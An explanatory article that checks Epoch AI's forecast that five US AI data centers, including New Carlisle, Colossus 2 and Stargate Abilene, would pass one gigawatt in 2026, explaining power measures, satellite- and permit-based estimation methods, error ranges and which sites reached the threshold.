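# Epoch AI's forecast that single AI data centers would pass one gigawatt in 2026

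## What Epoch AI forecast and what one gigawatt measures

AI data centers are buildings, or groups of buildings, full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. Companies usually state a site's size in electrical power, because the electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites in the United States would each reach about one gigawatt of power capacity during 2026. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one nuclear reactor.

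Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on the development of AI. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The volunteers founded the institute after their 2022 paper on the growth of computing in AI training drew attention. Most of its money comes from grants and donations. It also has contracts with organizations that have a stake in what it studies, including Google, the UK's science and technology department and the Electric Power Research Institute. Google owns several data centers that the institute tracks, but none of the five in the forecast.

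### The forecast of 4 November 2025

Epoch AI published the forecast in the launch announcement for its public database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub. It predicted that five of the sites it tracked would "likely cross the 1 GW mark of total facility power" during 2026, and gave a month for each.

| Site | Location | Main companies | Forecast month (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon, Anthropic | January |
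| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | February |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | Georgia | Microsoft | March ("borderline 1 GW") |
| Meta Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | May |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | OpenAI, Oracle | July |

Epoch AI gave a single probability, "likely", for all five sites together. Fayetteville is the only site it qualified individually, as "borderline". A companion report, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, names the same five sites as the main candidates to become the world's first gigawatt-scale AI data center, and gives early 2026 as the expected date. Epoch AI therefore forecast both that a first site would pass one gigawatt early in 2026 and that all five would do so by July, and either forecast could be right without the other.

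In a chart of construction times, Epoch AI defined the 1 GW threshold as the earliest point at which a site's total facility power reaches or exceeds one gigawatt, even if the campus is unfinished. The dates are less exact than a named month implies because the evidence comes from occasional snapshots. A site's capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW when a permit or satellite image first shows it above the threshold. Among the sites in the first release, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, so at least one of the five dates relied on a company's schedule.

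The first release of the database covered 13 large sites, all in the United States. Together they held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing capacity in terms of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated that this was around 15% of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered over the previous several years.

The institute already had a database of large AI computing systems, built from different evidence. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) lists its sources as research papers, news articles, press releases and existing rankings of supercomputers. Researchers ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to extract system names from the results, and then looked up the details by hand. The database therefore depended on what owners chose to publicize. In early 2025 it covered an estimated 10–20% of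 the world's GPU clusters by computing power. The share varied by owner and was 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. Each entry described a system at one moment, typically when it began operating.

For the new database, researchers estimated power mainly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite and aerial images, and checked the results against permits and company documents. They also followed each site's construction, which let them forecast power month by month. They still used company statements, but could now check them against other evidence.

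Epoch AI has since renamed the database "AI data centers" and extended it beyond the United States. By late November 2026 it held 96 sites. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that these sites accounted for 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

### Facility power, IT power and draw

People can mean at least three different things by a "one gigawatt" data center, and whether a site has reached that size often depends on the definition.

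IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment: the servers with their AI chips, the network that connects them, and data storage. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, and adds cooling, lighting and the losses from converting electricity to the form that servers need. Epoch AI links the two with a ratio called peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

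When researchers have no better evidence about a site, they assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other companies. The data center industry more often quotes ordinary PUE, which is the energy a facility consumes over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment consumes. Google reported an average ordinary PUE of 1.09 for 2025. Peak PUE should be somewhat higher because a site needs enough cooling for the hottest days of summer.

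Whether a site near one gigawatt of facility power passes that threshold can depend on the assumed peak PUE. Suppose a company builds a campus with 800 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power is 800 × 1.4 = 1,120 MW, which is above one gigawatt even though its IT power is a fifth below. If a hyperscaler ran the same servers with a peak PUE of 1.2, facility power would be 960 MW, and the campus would fall short by both measures. A site needs about 714 MW of IT power to reach one gigawatt of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and about 833 MW at 1.2.

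Real sites show similar gaps. For Stargate Abilene with two buildings operating, Epoch AI's database documentation lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. Across all 96 sites in the database, the totals are 15.1 GW and 19.6 GW, a ratio of 1.3, which Epoch AI also gave as the typical value at launch.

Both of these measure capacity, the most power that a site can use, rather than draw, the power that it uses at a given moment. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance. The invented campus with 1,120 MW of facility power would draw roughly 670 to 900 MW on average, and might seldom draw a full gigawatt. Epoch AI's own wording does not always follow this distinction. Its database page describes New Carlisle as "drawing 1,037 MW", although the number is an estimate of IT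 capacity.

The November 2025 forecast used facility power, but the database now puts IT power first. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) does too, and its chart shows only New Carlisle above 1,000 MW in November 2026. Readers who compare the forecast with that ranking without converting one measure to the other will judge the forecast too harshly. IT power has an advantage for comparing sites because it reflects how much computing equipment they can run, regardless of how efficiently they cool it.

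The definition of a single site also affects the total. Epoch AI treats one or more buildings as one data center if they are near each other, have the same operator or chip owner, and contain hardware specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, "near" means less than 10 km apart. The buildings don't have to share a network, so a gigawatt site in the database is not necessarily a single computer.

### Homes, dollars and chips

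Epoch AI compared one gigawatt to the electricity use of about a million American homes, which is slightly high. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average US household at around 29,000 watt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts on average. At that rate, a gigawatt supplies about 830,000 homes. The comparison also assumes that the site always runs at full capacity. At 60–80% of capacity, the equivalent is roughly 500,000 to 660,000 homes. The companion report to the launch instead compares one gigawatt to Seattle, which uses about that much power on average.

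A gigawatt of facility power typically costs around $30 billion to build and equip. At that rate, the five sites in the forecast would together cost about $150 billion by the time each reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Stargate Abilene, which its developer planned to expand to 1.2 GW, at $32 billion.

The cost per gigawatt is higher when only the power for computing equipment is counted, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI has revised its headline figure for this cost from $44 billion to $38 billion. The original figure included $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, electrical and mechanical equipment, labor and land. Those amounts are now $26 billion and $12 billion.

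The drop is probably due to a change of unit rather than a fall in prices. The launch announcement gave the cost per gigawatt of *server* power, while the current methodology gives it per gigawatt of *IT* power, which also includes equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power. Dividing the old cost components by 1.14 gives $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion, almost exactly the new ones. The typical cost per gigawatt of facility power has also stayed at $30 billion.

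Sites with the same power and cost may differ in how much computing they can do, because some chips perform far more arithmetic per watt than others. Researchers use H100e to measure this computing capacity. They add up the peak performance of a site's chips in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that they believe most of the largest training runs use, and divide by the peak performance of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A site capable of 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second therefore counts as about 255,000 H100e.

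Rankings by power and by computing capacity can differ considerably. In late November 2026, New Carlisle, whose owner Amazon designs its own chips, had about 10% more IT power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing capacity. At launch, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the most computing capacity of any site in 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, compared with about 100,000 H100e at the leading data centers of mid-2024.

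### The trend before the forecast

Seven months before the forecast, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, used the older database to measure how quickly the largest systems were growing. Their paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Peak computing performance doubled every nine months, or grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

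Power needs doubled roughly every year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, and grew more slowly than performance because newer chips were more efficient. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer that required 13 MW. By March 2025 it was xAI's first Colossus, which required about 300 MW. At that point Pilz and colleagues knew of no public report of an existing data center campus above one gigawatt.

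Colossus was at 300 MW in March 2025, and growth to 1,000 MW takes log₂(1,000/300) ≈ 1.74 doublings. If power keeps doubling once a year, the first one-gigawatt system would arrive around the end of 2026. One heading in the paper gives the doubling time as 13 months, which would move the date to early 2027. The paper's extrapolation, in heavily rounded numbers, shows 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW in June 2027. At the fast end of the confidence interval, the trend reaches one gigawatt in September 2026. Epoch AI forecast that New Carlisle would reach one gigawatt in January 2026, close to a year ahead of the central trend, and that four other sites would follow by July.

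Part of that lead comes from differences in method. Pilz and colleagues included cooling and power conversion, so their numbers are comparable to facility power, but they assumed a PUE of only 1.10 for 2025. Applying the newer database's default of 1.4 to Colossus would raise its estimated power from 300 MW to nearly 400 MW, and the trend would then cross one gigawatt earlier, in the summer of 2026. Pilz and colleagues also counted only systems on one contiguous campus, which is narrower than a group of buildings up to 10 km apart. The rest of the difference, around half a year, suggests that companies had begun to build faster than the 2019–2025 trend implied. Later measurements also suggest faster growth. According to findings on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity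 has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

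## How power is estimated from images, permits and chip counts

Few companies publish the power capacity of each building in a data center, so researchers at Epoch AI have to infer it. They estimate it with a model based on cooling units, a model based on chips, or both.

### Finding a site and reading its equipment

The researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After learning from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because the design matched that of an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in Ohio.

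Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent enough to show when a company clears land and adds roofs. Their resolution is about ten meters per pixel, so researchers buy sharper images, ideally with 30 centimeters or less per pixel, to count the fans on a cooling unit.

Three kinds of equipment together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top that sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are plain rectangular units in rows beside the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab covered in metal frames and cables. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author worked on Epoch AI's database, distinguishes cooling towers, which have a few very large fans, from air-cooled chillers, which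 have many small ones that only the sharpest images show.

Data centers normally need air-quality permits because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit documents give details that images can't, including the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, but some install much less, and this is becoming more common at the largest sites. Epoch AI therefore checks generator totals against other evidence.

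Permits and company statements may not match what has been built. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permission for 15. In the United Arab Emirates, a developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image taken 18 days before the announcement showed workers had not finished laying the foundations.

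### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment a building can run. Epoch AI's cooling model is a regression, a statistical formula that researchers fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Another formula then gives the IT power of the site:

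IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat the equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. Researchers then multiply IT power by peak PUE to get facility power. Suppose a building has 100 chillers of 2 MW each and a cooling overhead of 1.1, a value invented for this example. Its IT power is 200 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 182 MW, and with a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power is about 255 MW.

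Epoch AI tested the model on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies a capacity of 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or about 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the prediction.

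This result supports estimating cooling capacity from fans, but not estimating IT power from cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half of the cooling capacity in the example. Google may have installed far more cooling than its servers need, or the towers may not run at their nominal rating. In either case, applying the formula to the towers alone would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of two or more.

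The model also depends on identifying equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers initially mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size. They therefore calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

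The fan count shows how the error arose. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, slightly larger than those in Omaha. Each Omaha fan accounts for about 15 MW of cooling, but if 369 MW is right, each Fairwater fan accounts for only about 2 MW. Such a mistake can make a building appear to exceed one gigawatt when its capacity is less than half that. Researchers caught this one because the result was absurd for a single building, but the same error spread over a large campus might have looked plausible.

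Fairwater's capacity is still in dispute. *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04*, by the satellite and drone monitoring company SynMax, lists 114 MW for the first facility's two halls, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. SynMax's thermal drone flight in August 2026 found part of the cooling array warm, which suggests that the equipment was under partial load. This can't settle the dispute, because a thermal image shows whether equipment is running, not how much power it can support.

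### From chips to megawatts

When researchers know how many chips a site has, they can calculate its power without the cooling equipment:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in its server. Epoch AI based the factor of 1.14, the ratio of IT power to server power, on expert advice and a reference design for an Nvidia server. It considers this chip-count model more trustworthy than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish the chip counts it requires.

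Colossus 2 is an exception because its owner, SpaceX, had to describe it to investors before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's registration document, the *S-1/A*, lists a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power", or roughly 1.9 kW per processor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats the 210 MW as server power, so the cluster's IT power is 210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW. Each processor counts as about 2.53 H100s, which gives 278,000 H100e.

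These results depend on how two terms in the filing are read. If "compute power" already includes all IT equipment, the cluster has 210 MW of IT power, 12% less than the estimate. However, SpaceX defines a similar measure, nameplate compute draw, as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their "all-in power draw", excluding cooling and power distribution losses, which makes server power the more natural reading. "Processor" is ambiguous because a GB200 unit contains two GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that companies usually count single GPUs, and the power per chip supports this. Its estimate of 103 MW for a building with 50,000 such chips at Stargate Abilene works out at 1.8 kilowatts per chip, close to the value at Colossus 2.

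The cooling equipment provides a separate check on the chip-based estimate. An image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 MW, or 84% of that estimate. For a later stage of construction, in June 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 946 MW of IT power. It added the 430 MW of compute power already running and the 400 MW that SpaceX expected from its next expansion, then multiplied the total by 1.14. At that stage, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW. Epoch AI chose the highest of the three figures, but even the lowest would put facility power above one gigawatt at a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4.

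SpaceX put the combined nameplate compute draw of the two Colossus sites at 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for early April add up to about 730 MW of server power. SpaceX counts installed GPUs, so the difference may come from chips that were in place but not yet running.

### New Carlisle, where the cooling is out of sight

Neither model applies easily to Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. The buildings cool their servers mainly with outside air, according to a fact sheet from Amazon Web Services (2026), so they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead relies on regulatory filings, the efficiency of Amazon's chips, and reports by others.

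Epoch AI estimates 398 MW of IT power for seven buildings, 626 MW for 11 and 910 MW for 16. It also estimates 284 MW for five similar buildings at another Amazon site. All four estimates come to about 57 MW per building, but researchers appear to have multiplied one value by the number of buildings, so the agreement isn't evidence that the estimates are right. Any error in that value applies to every building and doesn't average out. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the estimate for 16 buildings is 1,092 MW of facility power. If the true value per building were 9% lower, they would fall short of one gigawatt.

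In October 2025, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which provides one check on the power estimate. Dividing 398 MW by that number gives about 800 watts per chip, including each chip's share of servers and networks.

Air permits for backup generators provide another way to estimate a campus's power. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station*, an entry in a public database of power plants, lists diesel backup capacity from two Indiana permits, 654 MW for one phase of the campus and 654.3 MW for another, or 1,308 MW in total. Epoch AI estimates that the 18 buildings now standing have 1,037 MW of IT power, which implies 1,244 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. If the permits cover those same buildings, the generators could supply that with 5% to spare. However, Amazon may have installed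 spare generators, so the permits are better evidence of an upper limit than of the actual capacity.

Global Energy Monitor, citing a post on X, lists 1,124.5 MW of backup power for the planned expansion of 14 buildings. This is also about 5% more than the facility power that Epoch AI's projection implies. The match is weak evidence because Epoch AI based its projection on an air permit application from May 2026.

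Anyone can inspect such files. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024) directed residents to copies of the first campus's draft permit online and in the New Carlisle library. The plans continue to change. The department's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) announced in September that Amazon had applied to add two generators and modify others. Inspectors had already found two generators rated at 1,600 kilowatts each where the state had approved 1,500, according to the local radio station WVPE (2026). The total difference of 0.2 MW is too small to affect the estimate, but it confirms that installed equipment can differ from the permit. Amazon told the local television station ABC57 for *The Real Story* that its applications cover 911 generators across its two New Carlisle campuses.

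There is less evidence from the electricity supply. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that the campus will draw 2.2 GW when all 30 buildings then planned are complete. That is 73 MW per building, close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 68 MW of facility power per building. However, the 2.2 GW is a press figure for a future campus, not a utility's measurement.

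### Deciding when a building starts running

A building counts toward a site's capacity only once it is operational, and satellite images seldom show that directly. For New Carlisle, researchers use a rule of thumb that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete, and they adjust the date when other equipment looks unfinished. They counted Buildings 8–11 as operational in December 2025, more than seven months after the roofs were complete. For Buildings 17 and 18, they assumed that the roofs were finished in late January, then added five months under the rule and four more for unfinished equipment and testing, which gave a date of 19 October 2026. The latest high-resolution image was from 3 June, when work on the generators and cooling was still under way, so no image confirms the step from 910 to 1,037 MW that took the site past one gigawatt of IT power.

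At Stargate Abilene, researchers looked for complete rows of chillers and for neatly parked cars in place of trucks and construction equipment. They also used statements by Oracle, which owns the chips. On 22 April 2026, Oracle said 200 MW was operational, enough for two buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from the air since March, so Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* allowed another month after Oracle's statement and dated them to 23 May.

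Epoch AI estimated by analogy when the last two buildings would start running. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly the same as Building 3 had in September 2025. The researchers assumed that Building 3 had started running seven months after that, in April, so they expected Building 8 to start in early November. But their own timeline lists Building 3 as starting on 23 May, almost eight months after the September image. Using that date would move the estimate for Building 8 to the second half of November.

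Drones with infrared cameras can show that a building is giving off heat. At Meta Prometheus, some of the servers are in large weatherproof tents. A satellite image from May 2026 showed a group of six tents that looked structurally complete but not yet operational. When a drone filmed the site in infrared on 31 August, the roof vents of only four of the six were bright, so about 67% of the group was running. At the gas plant beside them, 138.8 MW of the 200 MW of turbine capacity was operating, or 69%.

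Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* therefore added four tents and 103 MW of IT power to its estimate. The evidence from the vents and turbines agrees closely, which is good evidence that the four tents were in use by that date, though they may have started weeks earlier. Infrared works less well on other designs. On SynMax's flight over Fairwater, one hall gave no strong signal because its cooling units are on its sides. The midday sun had also warmed idle surfaces.

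### How large the errors are

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that researchers can't easily learn the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. Product specifications give this view some support, since they suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

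Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In two cases where researchers learned the true cooling capacity, the predictions were almost exact. Where they had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. However, the researchers had tuned the model partly on these reference values, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. The range therefore probably understates the error at a new site. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

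Later disclosures have mostly matched the estimates. Epoch AI had estimated the first Colossus at 340 MW of IT power before Anthropic, which rents the site, announced in May 2026 that it had more than 300 MW. An earlier estimate based on cooling equipment alone ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW.

A factor of 1.4 is large for a claim about a threshold. If the estimate is exactly one gigawatt, the true value is probably between 714 and 1,400 MW. The table below gives approximate probabilities based on this uncertainty, assuming that overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

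| Estimated power | Chance that the true value is above 1 GW |
|---|---|
| 0.9 GW | 34% |
| 1.0 GW | 50% |
| 1.1 GW | 64% |
| 1.2 GW | 76% |
| 1.3 GW | 84% |
| 1.4 GW | 90% |

These probabilities apply to IT power. Facility power is less certain because it also depends on the peak PUE, which researchers often have to assume. Estimates deserve more confidence than the table shows for sites with a reliable chip count or a direct company report, and perhaps less for sites like New Carlisle, where the cooling model doesn't work.

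Several sources helped Epoch AI estimate the power of Stargate Abilene. It had six estimates of facility power per building, between 139 and 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. At 147 MW, the campus passes one gigawatt with its seventh building. It would need only six buildings at 190 MW and all eight at 139 MW, so the choice of estimate changes the expected date. Oracle narrowed the range in September 2026, when it said that six buildings represented 618 MW. That matches the 103 MW of IT power per building that the site's developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. With a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power is 144 MW per building, or 1,009 MW for seven buildings.

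## Which of the five sites reached one gigawatt in 2026

By early December 2026, three of the five sites had probably passed one gigawatt of facility power, all of them later than forecast. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville and Meta's Prometheus had not. Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had also passed one gigawatt of IT power, a stricter threshold than the forecast used.

The IT power figures in the table come from Epoch AI's database in early December. Facility power for New Carlisle assumes a peak PUE of 1.2. For Colossus 2, Fayetteville and Prometheus, the range comes from using Epoch AI's two default values, 1.2 and 1.4. For Abilene, the lower figure assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, and the higher one uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building.

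| Site | Forecast month (2026) | Latest IT power | Implied facility power | Month facility power passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1,246 MW | 1,495–1,744 MW | June 2026 |
| Fayetteville (now "Fairwater Atlanta") | March | 636 MW | 763–890 MW | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May | 676 MW | 811–946 MW | Not reached, expected in 2027 |
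| Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1,154–1,176 MW | November 2026 (estimated) |

### New Carlisle: two months late

At the end of December 2025, Epoch AI counted 11 working buildings at New Carlisle, with 626 MW of IT power, or about 750 MW for the whole facility. The next five buildings already had roofs, but an image from 9 February showed that several of their generators were unfinished. Researchers estimated from the pace of earlier buildings that these five started running around 23 March. That brought the campus to 910 MW of IT power, or about 1,092 MW in total.

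Cleanview, a research company that tracks data centers and their power supplies, found the same month using its own satellite analysis. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026 and calls it the first gigawatt data center. This agreement supports the date more than the power capacity, because satellite images show when the buildings were finished but not how much power they can use.

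The March estimate is also close to the threshold. Given Epoch AI's usual factor-of-1.4 error, there was about a 63% chance that New Carlisle had more than one gigawatt of facility power in March. Two more buildings in October raised the estimate to 1,244 MW and the chance to about 80%. If the power per building is a tenth lower than Epoch AI assumes, the campus passed one gigawatt in October instead of March. The October estimate for IT power was 1,037 MW, which gives about a 55% chance that IT power was above one gigawatt.

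### Colossus 2 and the dispute with Musk

In mid-January 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI owned Colossus 2, announced on X that the site was operational. Teslarati reported that Musk called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April.

Epoch AI disputed this on 19 January. It agreed that the site was running, but said the cooling equipment could not support 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) gives the cooling capacity as 350 MW. Epoch AI also moved the date it expected the site to reach one gigawatt from February to May.

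At the roughly 1.9 kW of server power per processor that SpaceX later disclosed, 550,000 chips need about 1.2 GW of IT power. That is more than three times what the cooling could support, a gap too large for ordinary estimation error to explain. The site's electricity supply was also too small. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that Colossus 2 still had no utility power in May 2026 and ran entirely on gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In late 2025 the 27 turbines there had a combined capacity of 495 MW. xAI would have had to double that capacity within weeks to run a gigawatt site in January.

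SpaceX's registration document also supports Epoch AI. It lists a second cluster with 220 MW of compute power, which Epoch AI dates to April, so only the first cluster, with 239 MW of IT power, was running when Musk made the announcement. His number is a better fit for what xAI was building than for what it was running. It is too high even if the older Colossus site is included. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that site at 340 MW, which brings the January total to about 580 MW of IT power, or roughly 810 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

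Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 490 MW of IT power in April, when Musk had promised 1.5 GW, and at 946 MW on 15 June. The June estimate implies between 1,135 and 1,324 MW of facility power. Colossus 2 therefore passed one gigawatt four months later than the original forecast and one month later than the revised one.

Cleanview's turbine count provides a check on the June estimate that doesn't depend on the cooling equipment or SpaceX's statements. In images from mid-May, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines totaling 1.3 GW. That is enough for 946 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, with about 13% to spare. At a PUE of 1.4, the site would need slightly more than the turbines could supply, so either the true PUE was lower or xAI added generation before mid-June. Under either explanation, the site is above one gigawatt.

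The turbines are also a legal risk. Mississippi's environmental regulator treats the mobile turbines as exempt from permits for up to a year, and environmental and civil rights groups have sued over their use. When the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction in May, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e. It revised the estimate between 6 November, when New Carlisle still led its ranking, and 6 December, when the Chinese news site TMTPost repeated the new power figure in *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. The chips may have started running before the revision. In August, Epoch AI had not expected the next expansion, a third building, until February 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) describes a new building at the site, probably the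 same one, that took only about five months to construct.

The new estimate is 5% above the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI forecast for Colossus 2 in 2026. The previous estimate was 1,112,000 H100e, about a fifth below the forecast. The forecast appears to reflect xAI's plans for 550,000 Blackwell chips, which at about 2.53 H100e each come to 1.39 million.

Musk said in a post on 29 November that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power utility, would add almost one gigawatt (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026). The utility has not confirmed the amount or a date, and its last documented approval specifies only a supply above 100 MW. A week later Musk said that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days. TMTPost calculates that this would bring it to about 2.5 GW. After January, images or filings will be needed to support Musk's dates.

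### Stargate Abilene: probably over the line in November

The delay at Abilene became clear in April, when Oracle said that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that researchers had already counted four buildings and had to reduce the count to two. They changed the date for the third and fourth buildings from 1 April to late May, and for the last two from July to November.

Even late May may have been too early, because Cleanview, citing a press release from the developer Crusoe, reported that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June. Crusoe had started building them in March 2025 and planned to finish within a year. The first two had gone up in record time, but Cleanview also cited a report in The Information that the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

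On 10 September Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That implies 865 to 882 MW of facility power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the database, shows that researchers added the fifth and sixth buildings on 28 October, seven weeks after Oracle's statement. In the log, the total rose to 824 MW on 1 November, the date the researchers had estimated for the last two buildings.

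The evidence for that last step is much weaker. Oracle gave no date for the final two buildings. The most recent high-resolution image is from late July, when Epoch AI judged them structurally complete but still being fitted out. Epoch AI's usual error matters less here than at New Carlisle, since Oracle and Crusoe agree on the power per building. The uncertainty is whether both buildings are running. With only seven buildings running, the campus would have 721 MW of IT power and would pass one gigawatt only if its peak PUE were at least 1.39. Another delay like the one at the third and fourth buildings could move the crossing into 2027.

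### Fayetteville: finished, but smaller than expected

Epoch AI had called Fayetteville "borderline", but it turned out to be well below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 321 MW from October 2025, with two buildings, and 636 MW from 14 June 2026, with all four, and projects no further growth. To reach one gigawatt of facility power, the site would need a peak PUE of 1.57, well above either default.

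Construction finished about three months after the forecast month, but the site would still have fallen short of one gigawatt if it had finished on time, because Epoch AI's estimate of the four buildings' power is now lower than it was at launch. The forecast must have referred to these four buildings, because workers were still putting up the shells of two others in May 2026. Epoch AI therefore expected around 250 MW of facility power per building at launch, and its current estimate implies 191 to 223 MW.

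Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft is the tenant of the two newer buildings. If it is, and the buildings match the earlier pairs, the campus would reach about 1.14 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. That would probably happen in 2027 at the earliest, since the fourth building began operating eight months after its roof was nearly complete.

### Prometheus: a lower count and a wait for power

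Epoch AI found that some buildings at Prometheus were late and removed others from its count. On 10 April it excluded five data centers and one of the tents after an industry expert said they weren't the AI facilities researchers had assumed. This cut the site's expected final computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Estimates of its past capacity have also changed. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites lists Prometheus at 490,000 H100e in late February 2026, while the site's own timeline now gives 419,000 for that date. Neither revision means that Meta built anything late.

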